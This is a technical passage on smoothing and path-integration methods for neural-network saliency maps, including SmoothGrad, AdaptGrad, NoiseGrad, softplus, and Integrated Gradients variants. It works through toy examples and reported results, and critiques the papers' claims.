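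The right amount of blur also depends on what the map is for. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) presents theory and experiments in which smoothing makes maps vary less with the sample of training data and the random steps of the training algorithm. This helps a scientist who trains a network to find out which parts of a scan are associated with a disease, because the peculiarities of one training run are a nuisance. But for an engineer asking why a particular network failed, those peculiarities may be the answer. This is the trade-off between stability and fidelity in the paper's title. Until there is a rule for choosing σ that takes the network into account, it seems sensible to show the map at several values of σ and state them.

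### Pixel values that cannot occur

Adding noise to a white pixel makes it brighter than white in half of the copies. No real image contains such a value, and the network never met one in training. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, counted how often this happens. They took 1,000 random ImageNet images, with 50 copies each and σ at 20% of the range. Every image had some values out of range, and overall 12.62% of the noisy pixel values were. (If pixel values were spread evenly over the range, the figure would be 16%.)

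The paper is an early version of *AdaptGrad*, published at NeurIPS 2025, which proposes a separate noise level for every pixel value:

σᵢ = min(xᵢ − x_min, x_max − xᵢ) / (√2 · erfinv((1 + c)/2))

The numerator is the distance from the pixel's value to the nearer end of the range. In the denominator, erfinv is the inverse error function and c is a confidence level, usually 0.95, which makes the denominator 2.24. The noise then has to exceed 2.24 standard deviations to carry the pixel past the nearer end. The paper presents c as the share of values that stay in range, which would mean 5% leave, but under the formula at most 2.5% can.

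| Pixel value (range 0 to 1) | Out of range, σ = 0.2 | AdaptGrad's σᵢ | Out of range, AdaptGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2% | 0.223 | 2.5% |
| 0.8 | 16% | 0.089 | 1.3% |
| 0.95 | 40% | 0.022 | 1.3% |
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 0% |

A mid-grey pixel gets slightly more noise than under SmoothGrad, and a black or white one gets none. Clipping the noisy values to the valid range would be a simpler fix, but it darkens white areas. With σ = 0.2, a white pixel would average 0.92 instead of 1 over the clipped copies.

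SmoothGrad measures every pixel's sensitivity at the same scale, but AdaptGrad varies the noise by pixel. It measures a grey pixel at a scale ten times coarser than a nearly white one, so comparing the two pixels' sensitivities mixes scales. The noise also changes from image to image, so the explanations of two images no longer describe the same blurred function.

When most input values are at the ends of their range, as in the black background of an MNIST digit, AdaptGrad adds little noise and should stay close to the plain gradient. The MNIST results fit this. Consistency, which checks whether a map depends on what the network has learned, was 0.0209 for the plain gradient, 0.0203 for AdaptGrad and 0.0189 for SmoothGrad. Invariance, which checks whether a map survives adding a constant to all the data, was 0.3483, 0.3480 and 0.3625, in the same order. Zhou and colleagues read these numbers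 as a sign that both smoothing methods behave normally.

On ImageNet they measured sparseness, which is higher when a map concentrates on fewer pixels.

| Network | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | AdaptGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.542 | 0.533 | 0.561 |
| Inception v3 | 0.555 | 0.542 | 0.562 |
| ResNet50 | 0.563 | 0.554 | 0.566 |

AdaptGrad did best on all three networks, by a small margin on ResNet50. It also gave higher sparseness than SmoothGrad when combined with gradient × input, Integrated Gradients or noise in the weights. AdaptGrad also mostly did better on a fourth measure, the entropy of the map.

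These results do not show that AdaptGrad is more faithful. A map with one randomly chosen bright pixel would score extremely well on sparseness. The consistency check comes closest to measuring faithfulness, but a map can pass it by depending on training in any way, and AdaptGrad's score on this check was ordinary. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their measures of visual quality evaluate an explanation only indirectly.

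The argument that out-of-range values cause the remaining speckle also has a gap. The 2024 paper defines "inherent noise" as the probability of leaving the range, which does not measure how much the map changes as a result. A network still computes an output for brighter-than-white pixels, and its gradient there may or may not be unusual. Heavy grain can also make a photograph just as unlike the network's training images, even with every value in range. A direct test would hold the average noise level fixed, vary only the share of values out of range, and measure the change in the map.

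### Too few copies

Agarwal and colleagues distinguish the expected SmoothGrad score, an average over all possible noise, from the empirical score, an average over a finite sample of noisy copies. The difference between the two is sampling error. If one pixel's gradient has standard deviation s over the noisy copies, its average over n copies has a standard error of s/√n. With 50 copies, the standard error is about 14% of s. Halving it takes 200 copies, and reducing it to 1% of s takes 10,000.

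Whether a 14% sampling error is small depends on the pixel. For the ripple function x + 0.01·sin(1000x) at σ = 0.005, the error is as large as the slope, so the estimate has the wrong sign in about one run in six. Running SmoothGrad twice with different random seeds is an easy check, since any speckle that moves between the two maps is sampling error. Using the same seed every time makes the map reproducible but doesn't remove the error.

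Sampling error also complicates the case for AdaptGrad. In one example from the 2024 paper, the VGG-16 map settles at around 50 to 70 copies, but speckle is still visible at 100. The paper attributes this remaining speckle to out-of-range values. However, averaging 100 copies still leaves a tenth of the variation found in single copies, which may account for some of the speckle.

Hill, McKee and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothed Differentiation Efficiently Mitigates Shattered Gradients in Explanations*, introduced SmoothDiff, which avoids averaging over whole gradients. The gradient of a ReLU network with two hidden layers is a product of matrices,

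∇f = w₃ · D₂ · W₂ · D₁ · W₁

where the W's and w₃ hold weights and each D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. Noise in the input leaves the weights alone and affects only the D's. SmoothDiff therefore works with expected Jacobians at the non-linearities. (A Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of a layer's outputs with respect to its inputs.) For a ReLU, the expected derivative is simply the probability that the unit is on, so a unit that is on in 70% of noisy copies passes back 0.7 of the signal. Once these probabilities are available, automatic differentiation can combine them in a single backward pass.

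This is exact for a network with one hidden layer. In the saturated network y = 1 − max(0, 1 − i₁ − i₂) at (1, 1), with σ = 0.2, it gives each input a smoothed gradient of 0.0002, which an average over 50 noisy copies almost always misses. More accurate averaging does not remove the saturation itself.

With more than one layer of ReLUs, multiplying expected Jacobians requires an assumption. The average of a product equals the product of the averages only if the factors are uncorrelated. Here that means that whether a unit is on must tell nothing about whether the units before and after it on the same path are on. Take the function

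f(x) = max(0, max(0, x))

at x = 0. The second ReLU is redundant, since it is on exactly when the first one is. Under symmetric noise both are on half the time, so the true smoothed slope is 1/2. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 1/4, and a chain of ten such units would give about 0.001. Real layers mix many units, so their correlations will be weaker than this, but units in successive layers respond to the same noisy image and cannot be fully independent. SmoothDiff thus trades a random error, which shrinks with more copies, for a systematic one.

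Hill and colleagues report that SmoothDiff is over two orders of magnitude faster than SmoothGrad, but the speed-up depends on how precise the SmoothGrad map is. SmoothDiff needs at least one forward and one backward pass, about as much computation as SmoothGrad needs for one noisy copy, so it can be at most about 50 times faster than SmoothGrad with 50 copies. A speed-up of more than 100 makes sense when SmoothGrad uses hundreds of copies or more. Users who want that precision benefit from SmoothDiff, provided that its error from correlated units is smaller than the sampling error it replaces.

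Blurring the finished map also gives a smooth picture and takes even less computation. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) tried this with Integrated Gradients and gradient × input, arranging several images in a grid and checking whether the attribution for a class fell on the right one. Blurring located the right image significantly better than SmoothGrad did, except for gradient × input on a ResNet18, but it also let some attribution leak across the borders between images. Blurring assumes nothing about the network at neighbouring inputs, so its success suggests that a good localisation score is weak evidence that SmoothGrad has found the right scale of the function.

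### Noise in the weights

Noise can also be applied to the network instead of the image. Bykov and co-workers proposed NoiseGrad, which multiplies the weights by random factors with mean 1, computes the gradient at the unchanged input, and averages the gradients over many perturbed networks. FusionGrad also adds noise to the input.

In a ReLU network, NoiseGrad's average gradient differs from the plain gradient only if the noise switches units on or off. The gradient is a sum over active paths, and each path contributes a product of different weights. Multiplying these weights by independent factors with mean 1 leaves the average product unchanged as long as no unit switches. NoiseGrad therefore has the same problem with saturation as SmoothGrad. In the two-input network at (1, 1), factors with a standard deviation of 0.2 on the two input weights turn the hidden unit on in only about 2 of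 10,000 draws, exactly as often as input noise of the same size does.

NoiseGrad avoids unrealistic images, but it averages over networks with slightly different weights, none of which made the prediction. That may be acceptable if the perturbed networks behave like the original. It is harder to justify if the purpose is to find a fault in the original weights.

Zhou and colleagues compared the three methods on pre-trained image classifiers. The table shows their results for Gaussian noise and the number of gradients their recommended settings require. Higher is better for both scores.

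| Method | Gradients per map | Localisation | Sparseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 | 0.641 | 0.559 |
| SmoothGrad | 50 | 0.704 | 0.520 |
| NoiseGrad | 50 | 0.686 | 0.566 |
| FusionGrad | 2,500 | 0.709 | 0.328 |

NoiseGrad improved localisation without the loss of sparseness that came with SmoothGrad. FusionGrad needs 50 times as many gradients as SmoothGrad for a gain of 0.005 in localisation, and its maps were by far the most diffuse. Zhou and colleagues warn that even slight noise in the upper layers of large models can cause numerical errors. In the AdaptGrad experiments on MNIST, NoiseGrad matched the plain gradient to four decimal places on both checks, so the noise had practically no effect there.

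### Rounding off the ReLU

Another option is to replace every ReLU with softplus, log(1 + exp(kz))/k, and take the ordinary gradient of the softened network. This needs one pass and no random numbers. Softplus is equal to a ReLU averaged over logistic noise added to its input.

1. Let e be noise from the logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the Gaussian. The probability that e lies below t is S(kt), where S(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)). Its standard deviation is about 1.81/k, so a larger k means less noise.
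2. The blurred ReLU is R(z) = E[max(0, z + e)]. Its slope is the probability that the unit is on, which is P(e > −z) = 1 − S(−kz) = S(kz).
3. Far to the left, R is 0. Integrating the slope from there up to z gives R(z) = log(1 + exp(kz))/k.

Zhou and colleagues include the same density among their five shapes and call it the "Sigmoid kernel". Used as input noise in SmoothGrad, it gave a sparseness of 0.5202, practically the same as the Gaussian's 0.5200.

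Replacing every ReLU with softplus differs from adding logistic noise to the image, however. A unit max(0, w · x + b) depends on the image through w · x, so a blur of width 1.81/k at the unit corresponds to a blur of width 1.81/(k‖w‖) in the image. With k = 10, that width is 1.8 for a unit with ‖w‖ = 0.1 and 0.018 for one with ‖w‖ = 10. A single k therefore produces very different amounts of image blur for different units, which helps explain why *SmoothHess* says softplus offers only coarse control over the smoothing.

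Stacking softplus layers adds an error like the one in SmoothDiff. If softplus replaces both ReLUs in max(0, max(0, x)), the first has slope 1/2 at x = 0 and outputs log(2)/k, where the second has slope 2/3. The gradient is therefore 1/3 for every k, whereas blurring the input would give 1/2. The network's outputs also change, because each softplus exceeds the ReLU it replaces by up to log(2)/k. These differences can accumulate over layers until they change the scores or even the predicted class.

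*Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) also softens the hard on-off decisions, using a formula instead of repeated sampling. It presents this method as complementary to noise averaging and combines it with SmoothGrad and FusionGrad.

### Manipulated explanations

Softplus became prominent in this field as a defence against manipulated explanations. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) made barely visible changes to images that left the network's output almost the same but turned the explanation into a picture of their choice. In their best-known example, the new explanation of a photograph contained the words "this explanation was manipulated". The attack worked on gradients, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, among other methods.

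They built such an image by gradient descent on the pixels, minimising the squared difference between the current explanation and the target picture plus a penalty on any change in the output. When the explanation is itself a gradient, this requires second derivatives, and those of a ReLU network are zero inside every linear region. They therefore used softplus for the attack as well, with k large enough to stay close to the original network.

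They explain geometrically why this is possible. The inputs that share one output value form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. If the surface is sharply curved, a short step along it leaves the output unchanged but changes the gradient's direction a lot. Large curvature thus allows manipulation, and a smaller k reduces the curvature. When they explained the manipulated images with a sufficiently softened network, the maps resembled the original explanations again. They also proved the link between softplus and SmoothGrad for a single ReLU.

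Later experiments support the general idea. The attacks by Wang and colleagues had less effect on SmoothGrad than on plain gradients by most measures. But softening the network protects only the softened network's explanation, and the plain gradient of the original network remains as vulnerable to attack as before. An attacker who knows about the softening can also target the softened map directly, though the lower curvature should mean that the image has to be changed more. Robustness to attack also doesn't prove accuracy, because a network can be softened so much that its explanations are stable but describe the original network poorly. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* treats smoothed ReLU networks as surrogates for the original networks and measures the gap between them.

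### Totals that no longer match the output

The change of function also affects completeness when noise is combined with a method that has this property, such as Integrated Gradients. Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a straight line from the reference to the input and multiplies the average by the difference between input and reference.

The three-unit function f(x) = 2·max(0, x) − 3·max(0, x − 1) + max(0, x − 2) rises from 0 at the reference x = 0 to 2 at the input x = 1, and Integrated Gradients attributes exactly 2 to x. With noise of σ = 0.1, the total attribution depends on where the noise is added.

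- Smoothing the gradient at every point on the line gives a complete attribution for the blurred function. That function rises from 0.08 to 1.88, so x gets 1.80.
- Adding noise to the input only, and running Integrated Gradients from the fixed reference to each noisy copy, gives an average of 1.88, because each run is complete for its own copy.

Neither total equals the 2 that the original network produced. Rescaling the scores could correct the total, but when there are many features, it would not fix any errors in how the method divided the total among them.

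Smoothing can still be worth the loss of completeness. For the network max(0, a) − max(0, a − b), the gradient × input scores sum to the output, but all the credit moves from a to b when the input changes from (1, 1.01) to (1.01, 1). With the smoothed gradient at σ = 0.1, the scores at the first point are 0.53 for a and 0.48 for b. Before rounding, they sum to 1.005 rather than the output of 1, but swapping the two input values barely changes the split.

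## Integrated Gradients and the noise gathered along the path

SmoothGrad samples gradients in every direction around an input, so it rarely reaches a slope when the input lies deep in a flat region. Integrated Gradients (IG) samples gradients along the straight line from the reference input to the input. If the outputs at the two ends differ, the line must cross a slope, which makes IG an effective remedy for saturation. IG is much less effective against noise, much of which comes from the flat part of the line.

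### Completeness from the fundamental theorem of calculus

For a score F, an input x and a reference x′, IG gives feature i the attribution

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The number α gives the position on the line, from 0 at the reference to 1 at the input. The integral is the average of the partial derivative over the line, and the factor in front is the change in the feature's value from the reference to the input.

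Sundararajan and colleagues derive completeness from the fundamental theorem of calculus. The proof is short.

1. Let g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the score at position α. Then g(0) = F(x′) and g(1) = F(x).
2. As α grows, each feature moves at the constant speed xᵢ − x′ᵢ. By the chain rule, g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂F/∂xᵢ, with the derivatives taken at position α.
3. Integrating the right-hand side from 0 to 1, term by term, gives Σᵢ IGᵢ.
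4. By the fundamental theorem, the integral of g′ from 0 to 1 is g(1) − g(0). Therefore Σᵢ IGᵢ = F(x) − F(x′).

Kinks in a ReLU network don't affect the IG integral if the line only crosses them. But a line can also run along a kink, as the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) does for max(a, b). Most software sets the slope of a ReLU to 0 at the kink. IG then attributes the whole change in output to a if the network computes max(a, b) as a + max(0, b − a), and to b if the network computes it as b + max(0, a − b). The attributions sum to the correct total in both cases, but they differ even though the two networks compute the same function.

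In the saturated network y = 1 − max(0, 1 − i₁ − i₂), suppose the reference is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 1). At position α on the straight line between them, both inputs equal α, so the hidden unit receives 1 − 2α. The unit is on for the first half of the line, where the gradient is (1, 1), and off for the second half, where the gradient is (0, 0). The average gradient is therefore 0.5 for each input. Each input changes by 1, so each gets a score of 0.5, and the two scores sum to the change in y. SmoothGrad with σ = 0.2 gave each input 0.0002.

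The one-input function 1 − max(0, 1 − x) works the same way. The slope is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2, and 0 for the rest, so IG gives 2 · 0.5 = 1. Walker and colleagues print 2 for this example, which cannot be right because the output rises by only 1.

### Why a straight line

Completeness holds for any smooth path from the reference to the input, but different paths can divide the credit differently. If i₁ goes from 0 to 1 before i₂ changes, y increases only while i₁ is changing, so i₁ gets 1 and i₂ gets 0.

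Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line by symmetry. If swapping two features never changes the function, and the two have equal values at the input and at the reference, they should get equal scores. They argue that the straight line is the only single path that guarantees this. Averaging over every order in which the features could move does too, but gives different results. For min(x₁, x₂) with reference (0, 0) and input (1, 3), IG gives the whole change to x₁ because x₁ is the smaller value all along the line. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature one half. They call a preference between these results somewhat subjective.

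Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that other researchers have found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. They provide four new sets of axioms, each of which uniquely identifies IG within a class of methods. One set combines completeness, linearity, a zero score for unused features and a condition called symmetric monotonicity. These results give a principled reason to prefer IG, but completeness and linearity do not limit how noisy its map can be.

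### A ripple across the path

Consider a function of two inputs with a fine ripple in their difference:

F(a, b) = a + b + 0.01·sin(1000(a − b))

The ripple never changes F by more than 0.01. Setting either input from 1 to 0 lowers the output by about 1, so a sensible attribution at (1, 1) would be close to 1 for each. But a − b is 0 everywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and the gradient there is (11, −9). IG therefore gives 11 to a and −9 to b, which sum to 2 as completeness requires.

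The result is also unstable. Raising b from 1 to 1.003 changes the scores to 1.47 and 0.53.

Averaging along a line removes only the fluctuations that the line passes through. If the ripple had been in a + b, the line would have crossed hundreds of ripples and their slopes would have cancelled. SmoothGrad easily removes the ripple in a − b, because noise with σ = 0.005 moves a − b across several ripples and brings both smoothed gradients to about 1.

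The same thing can happen where the output has levelled off. There g′(α) is close to 0, but it is a sum over features, and large positive and negative terms can cancel. Suppose four pixels receive the following scores on the steep and flat parts of a line along which the output rises by 1.

| Pixel | Steep part | Flat part | IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.3 | −0.7 | −0.4 |
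| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| D | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Sum | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

The flat part adds only a tenth of the total, but it determines what the map looks like. Pixel C ranks first, and B, which ranked second on the steep part, now counts as evidence against the class.

With more pixels, much larger terms can cancel. If each of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour image carried a noise score of the same size with a random sign, the sum would typically be about 388 times that size, while the absolute values would add up to 150,528 times that size. Nearly all the noise visible in the picture would therefore cancel out in the total.

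Because of cancellation, sums over groups of features can also be more reliable than single scores. In a chemistry network studied by Sundararajan and colleagues, bonded pairs of atoms contributed 46% of the prediction score for one molecule in total, and unbonded pairs contributed −3%. In a related network, IG gave identical scores to several atoms with different neighbours, and the researchers traced this to a fault in the architecture, which did not fully combine atom features with pair features.

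### Measuring the flat part

Miglani and colleagues tested how much of an IG map comes from the plateau. They split the path at the point where the logit had completed 90% of its rise from reference to input. Left IG integrates from the reference to this point, and Right IG integrates from this point to the input. The two add up to ordinary IG. By completeness, the Left IG attributions sum to 90% of the rise and the Right IG attributions to 10%.

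The researchers used 2,500 images from the ImageNet validation set and three classifiers. They explained the logit of the labelled class, using an all-zero reference and 200 steps. In the table, a map's norm is the square root of the sum of its squared scores, and similarity is cosine similarity.

| Average over 2,500 images | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the line before the cut | 28% | 38% | 49% |
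| Norm of Right IG divided by norm of Left IG | 2.48 | 1.77 | 1.73 |
| Similarity of Left IG and Right IG | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Similarity of Left IG and full IG | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Similarity of Right IG and full IG | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

In Inception v3, 90% of the logit's rise came within the first 28% of the path. The rest of the path, the plateau, contributed only a tenth of the rise, but its attribution had about 2.5 times the norm of the attribution from the first part. In all three networks, the full map resembled the plateau's contribution more than the contribution from the rise. When the plateau was defined to start after 99% of the rise instead, it covered about half the path in Inception v3, and its attribution still had 1.57 times the norm of the rest. The ratio was 1.05 for ResNet-50 and 0.76 for VGG-19.

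Miglani and colleagues attribute the imbalance to the plateau's length, since individual gradients there are smaller but more numerous. Length would not be enough if those gradients were independent, because the gradients from the roughly 144 steps after the cut would then mostly cancel. The large norm suggests that much of the pattern persists from step to step, like the ripple across the path in the toy function. If so, the gradients on the plateau are poorly described as white noise along the path.

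The researchers tested whether dropping the plateau improves the map by setting pixels to zero in steps of 10% of the image, once from the highest-ranked down and once from the lowest-ranked up. The area between the two score curves is near 0 for an uninformative ranking and larger for a better one. They also measured the largest relative change in each map over ten small random changes to the image. Each cell below lists the results for Inception v3, ResNet-50 and VGG-19, in that order.

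| Attribution | Area between curves (higher is better) | Relative change (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Left IG | 0.284 / 0.171 / 0.142 | 0.53 / 0.77 / 0.60 |
| Full IG | 0.249 / 0.146 / 0.128 | 0.57 / 0.81 / 0.71 |
| Right IG | 0.157 / 0.088 / 0.081 | 0.67 / 0.91 / 0.90 |

Left IG did better than full IG on both measures in every network, increasing the area by 11% to 17%. The gain is consistent but modest, given how much of the map's norm Left IG discards. Right IG kept more than half the area of Left IG, so the many gradients on the plateau carry some signal, though they are less informative than those before it.

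The output can also stay flat because real contributions cancel out, as with 5a − 5b on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). IG correctly gives 5 to a and −5 to b, and any rule that ignores flat stretches would lose both. Miglani and colleagues therefore sensibly advise plotting the output and the size of the gradient along the line, and comparing the full map with Left IG if a plateau contributes a lot.

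### Changing the path or the weights

Several later methods keep the idea of accumulating gradients but change where they collect them or how they count them.

| Method | What it changes | New choice | Sum of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left IG | Stops before the plateau | Cut-off, such as 90% | 90% of the change in output |
| Guided IG | The path | Rule for which features move first | The change in output |
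| Integrated Decision Gradients | The weight of each point on the line | Weighting rule and sampling | Usually not the change in output |
| IG² | The path and the reference | Example from another class, layer, step size | The change from its own reference |
| SmoothTaylor | Random points near the input replace the line | Noise level, number of points | No fixed reference to compare with |
| Entropy-Regularized IG | How each step's change is divided | Temperature | The change in output |

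Kapishnikov and co-workers proposed **Guided IG** in 2021. *IG²* (Zhuo and Ge, 2024) describes its path as moving the features with the smallest partial derivatives first. Each step contributes the gradient times the movement, so delaying a feature until a spike in its gradient has passed can reduce the spike's contribution. But a large gradient may be a real signal, in which case the path wrongly shifts credit away from that feature.

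The evidence on Guided IG conflicts. Walker and colleagues tested it on 5,000 ImageNet images with three networks. Their insertion test adds the highest-ranked pixels to a blurred image, and their deletion test blacks them out. Both measure the area under the score curve. On ResNet101, Guided IG did better than IG on both tests, scoring 0.547 against 0.498 on insertion, where higher is better, and 0.155 against 0.181 on deletion, where lower is better. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, found it worse than IG on deletion in all six of their ImageNet networks, including ResNet101 (0.577 against 0.388). Since both groups tested that architecture, the difference probably comes from the trained weights, the settings or the details of the test. Guided IG is also slow. Each point on its path depends on the one before, so the gradients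 cannot be computed in parallel, and Myana and colleagues found that it took about 20 times as long as IG per step.

**Integrated Decision Gradients**, from Walker and colleagues, keeps the straight-line path of IG but multiplies the gradient at each point by g′(α), the slope of the output along the path, so gradients on a plateau get a weight near zero. It scored better than IG, Left IG, Guided IG and a method with an adversarial path on all twelve combinations of network and test. On ResNet101 it reached 0.592 on insertion and 0.108 on deletion.

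Part of that gain comes from a better choice of sample points. A first pass measures where the logit rises, and a second pass places most of the points there. In one example, 50 points placed this way gave a map as good as 600 evenly spaced ones. In a separate comparison on ResNet101, the weighting alone raised the insertion score from 0.513 to 0.546, and adding the new sampling raised it to 0.586.

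The method can violate completeness even when the function never decreases, although the paper states that it keeps IG's axiomatic properties in that case. The scores sum to the integral of g′(α)², not of g′(α). In the saturated two-input network, g′ is 2 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so each input gets 1 and the total is 2, though the output rose by only 1. Doubling a logit would quadruple every score. The map may still rank pixels well, but its values no longer measure how much each feature contributed. For 5a − 5b, the method gives both features a score of zero.

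**IG².** Zhuo and Ge let the network choose both the path and the reference.

1. Pick an image of another class as a counterfactual example.
2. Starting from the input, change the pixels by gradient descent so that the network's internal representation moves towards that of the example.
3. Keep all the intermediate images. They form the path, and the last one is the reference.
4. Integrate the gradient of the original class score along this path.

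A pixel that does little to turn one class into the other hardly changes in value along the path, so it receives little attribution even if its gradient is noisy. Under ordinary IG with a black reference, the same pixel would change by its full brightness. Zhuo and Ge report better attributions than earlier methods on photographs, digits, questions, faces and maps of faulty silicon wafers.

The attribution now explains something narrower, such as why the network classified the image as a Doberman rather than as the particular alternative in the example. Adversarial examples are also made by changing pixels through gradient descent, and Sundararajan and colleagues warn that using such an image as the reference can introduce its artefacts into the map. The risk may be lower here because matching an internal representation is a stricter requirement than changing the label.

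*Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2020) replaces the fixed reference with random points z drawn around the input. Its method, SmoothTaylor, averages (xᵢ − zᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ(z) over these points. Each term is what a first-order Taylor expansion around z assigns to feature i. With Gaussian noise, z = x + ε, so the method averages −εᵢ times the gradient at each noisy copy of the input.

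If f is linear, the gradient is a constant w, and SmoothTaylor's average of −εᵢ·wᵢ tends to zero as the number of points grows, so every feature ends up with no attribution, however large its weight. In general, Stein's lemma implies that the exact average for a feature is −σ² times the second derivative of the blurred function with respect to that feature. SmoothTaylor therefore measures curvature rather than sensitivity or contribution. In the saturated network at (1, 1) with σ = 0.5, it gives each input 0.05, while IG gives each 0.5.

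It nevertheless did well in tests on 1,000 ImageNet images. Goh and colleagues replaced the highest-ranked regions with random pixels and measured the area under the score curve. They also measured how much each map varied between neighbouring pixels. Lower scores are better on both measures. Each cell gives the score for DenseNet121, then ResNet152.

| Method | Area under score curve | Variation between pixels |
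|---|---|---|
| IG, reference of zeros | 23.63 / 22.87 | 1.52 / 1.51 |
| IG, one noise image as reference | 21.51 / 21.05 | 1.62 / 1.54 |
| IG, average over 20 noise references | 21.43 / 21.02 | 1.39 / 1.32 |
| SmoothTaylor, σ = 0.5, 200 points | 21.13 / 20.86 | 1.16 / 1.07 |

Using a noise image as IG's reference was enough to produce most of the improvement in the score curve. SmoothTaylor's clear advantage was in smoothness. Choosing σ separately for each image lowered the area under the curve further, to 19.55 and 19.30, but part of that gain is expected because σ was chosen to minimise the same area.

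With σ at 0.001, SmoothTaylor performed about as badly as IG with a zero baseline. Goh and colleagues suggest that such small noise keeps the points inside one linear region, where the gradient is the same everywhere, so averaging has no effect. The exact SmoothTaylor attribution inside one linear region is also zero, so the map would show only sampling error.

**Entropy-Regularized IG.** The newest of these methods starts from the change in output at each step of the line, δf, and divides it among the features with a softmax over squared gradients:

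wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ)

where gᵢ is the partial derivative for feature i and τ is a temperature. A high τ makes the shares nearly equal, and a low one gives most of the change to the features with the largest gradients. Where the output is flat, δf is close to 0 and there is almost nothing to divide, so large opposing scores cannot build up.

Myana and colleagues compared it with five other methods. On ResNet101 it scored 0.489 on insertion, against 0.395 for IG, and its maps overlapped the labelled objects better, at 0.162 against 0.078. IDGI, a related method that divides each step in proportion to the squared gradients, did about equally well on the tests that use only the ranking of pixels. Myana and colleagues also claim a gain in stability over IG of up to four orders of magnitude. On ResNet101 the largest change in the map was about 8,000 times smaller than for IG, but that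 measure depends on the size of the scores, which are tiny because the method spreads each change over so many pixels. A measure that corrects for size still shows a 28-fold gain.

A method can also easily get this kind of stability by spreading credit evenly, whether or not the features affect the output. If we add a third input that the two-input network ignores, the scores at τ = 3 are 0.37 for each of the original inputs and 0.26 for the ignored one. The researchers chose τ = 3 after trying values from 0.001 to 1,000. The shares are also always positive. For 2a − b from (0, 0) to (1, 1), b gets 0.27, although it lowers the output by 1. An appendix to the paper discusses a signed version. The right temperature also depends on the scale of the score, since doubling the score has the same effect on the shares as dividing τ by four.

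### The reference decides what can show up

The factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for any feature that has the same value in the input and the reference, so IG gives that feature zero attribution, whatever its gradient. Black pixels therefore disappear from a map with a black reference, as they do under gradient × input. In an example from Zhuo and Ge, a Doberman's dark coat gets no attribution but the white background does. The factor also scales any noise in the average gradient, and with a black reference it scales the noise most at white pixels.

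In the saturated network at (1, 1), the scores change with the reference as follows.

| Reference | y at the reference | Score of i₁ | Score of i₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| (0, −1) | −1 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All four rows satisfy completeness, and each is valid for its own comparison. In the last row, i₁ alone already saturates the network, so the output stays constant along the path to the input and there is no change to attribute.

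Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference that contains no signal and that the model scores near zero. For many classifiers, a black image and an image of random noise both meet these conditions, though they found that black may give cleaner edges. Goh and colleagues object that both images are unlike anything in the training data. Miglani and colleagues used a reference of zeros that was a grey image, because the usual rescaling of pixel values puts zero near the average, so mid-grey pixels receive little or no attribution.

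Averaging IG over several references reduces the problem. Researchers have used noise images, a black image paired with a white one, and samples of the training data. The averaged scores sum to the output at the input minus the average output at the references. A pixel gets a score of zero only if it matches every reference or its contributions cancel. But each extra reference needs its own integral, and researchers don't agree on which set is best.

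### How many steps

A computer approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at m points along the path. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were enough to come within 5% of the integral, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network whose output varied more sharply.

For a single kink, the error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of points. The approximation formula for Integrated Gradients places the points at α = 1/m, 2/m, …, 1. In the two-input network, this gives each input 0.4 with five points, 0.48 with 50 and 0.495 with 200. With 50 points, placing each one in the middle of its interval gives exactly 0.5.

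A gradient that fluctuates quickly is harder to integrate numerically. For example, the function x + 0.01·sin(1000x) rises by 1.008 between 0 and 1, while its slope completes about 159 cycles over that interval.

| Points | Estimated attribution |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.08 |
| 159 | 9.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.005 |

With 159 points, nearly all of them fall close to the top of a cycle, so the estimate is far worse than with 50. A real network's gradients are unlikely to fluctuate so regularly. But unless the points are spaced more closely than the fluctuations, they are only a sample of the gradients along the line, and the result for a single pixel has a sampling error much like SmoothGrad's.

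Sundararajan and colleagues advise comparing the sum of the scores with the change in output and adding points if the two disagree. The two can agree even when the map is inaccurate, because errors in different pixels can cancel. Doubling the number of points and comparing the two maps pixel by pixel is a stricter test. The sum cannot be used to check Entropy-Regularized IG, because the shares at each step add up to 1, which makes the total correct with any number of points, even one.

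Adding points brings the map closer to the exact integral, which includes the noise. In the function with a ripple across the path, the gradient is the same everywhere on it, so a single point already gives the exact scores of 11 and −9. Each point also requires a backward pass, so 200 points take 200 passes, whereas DeepLIFT needs only one.

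## DeepLIFT and differences from a reference activation

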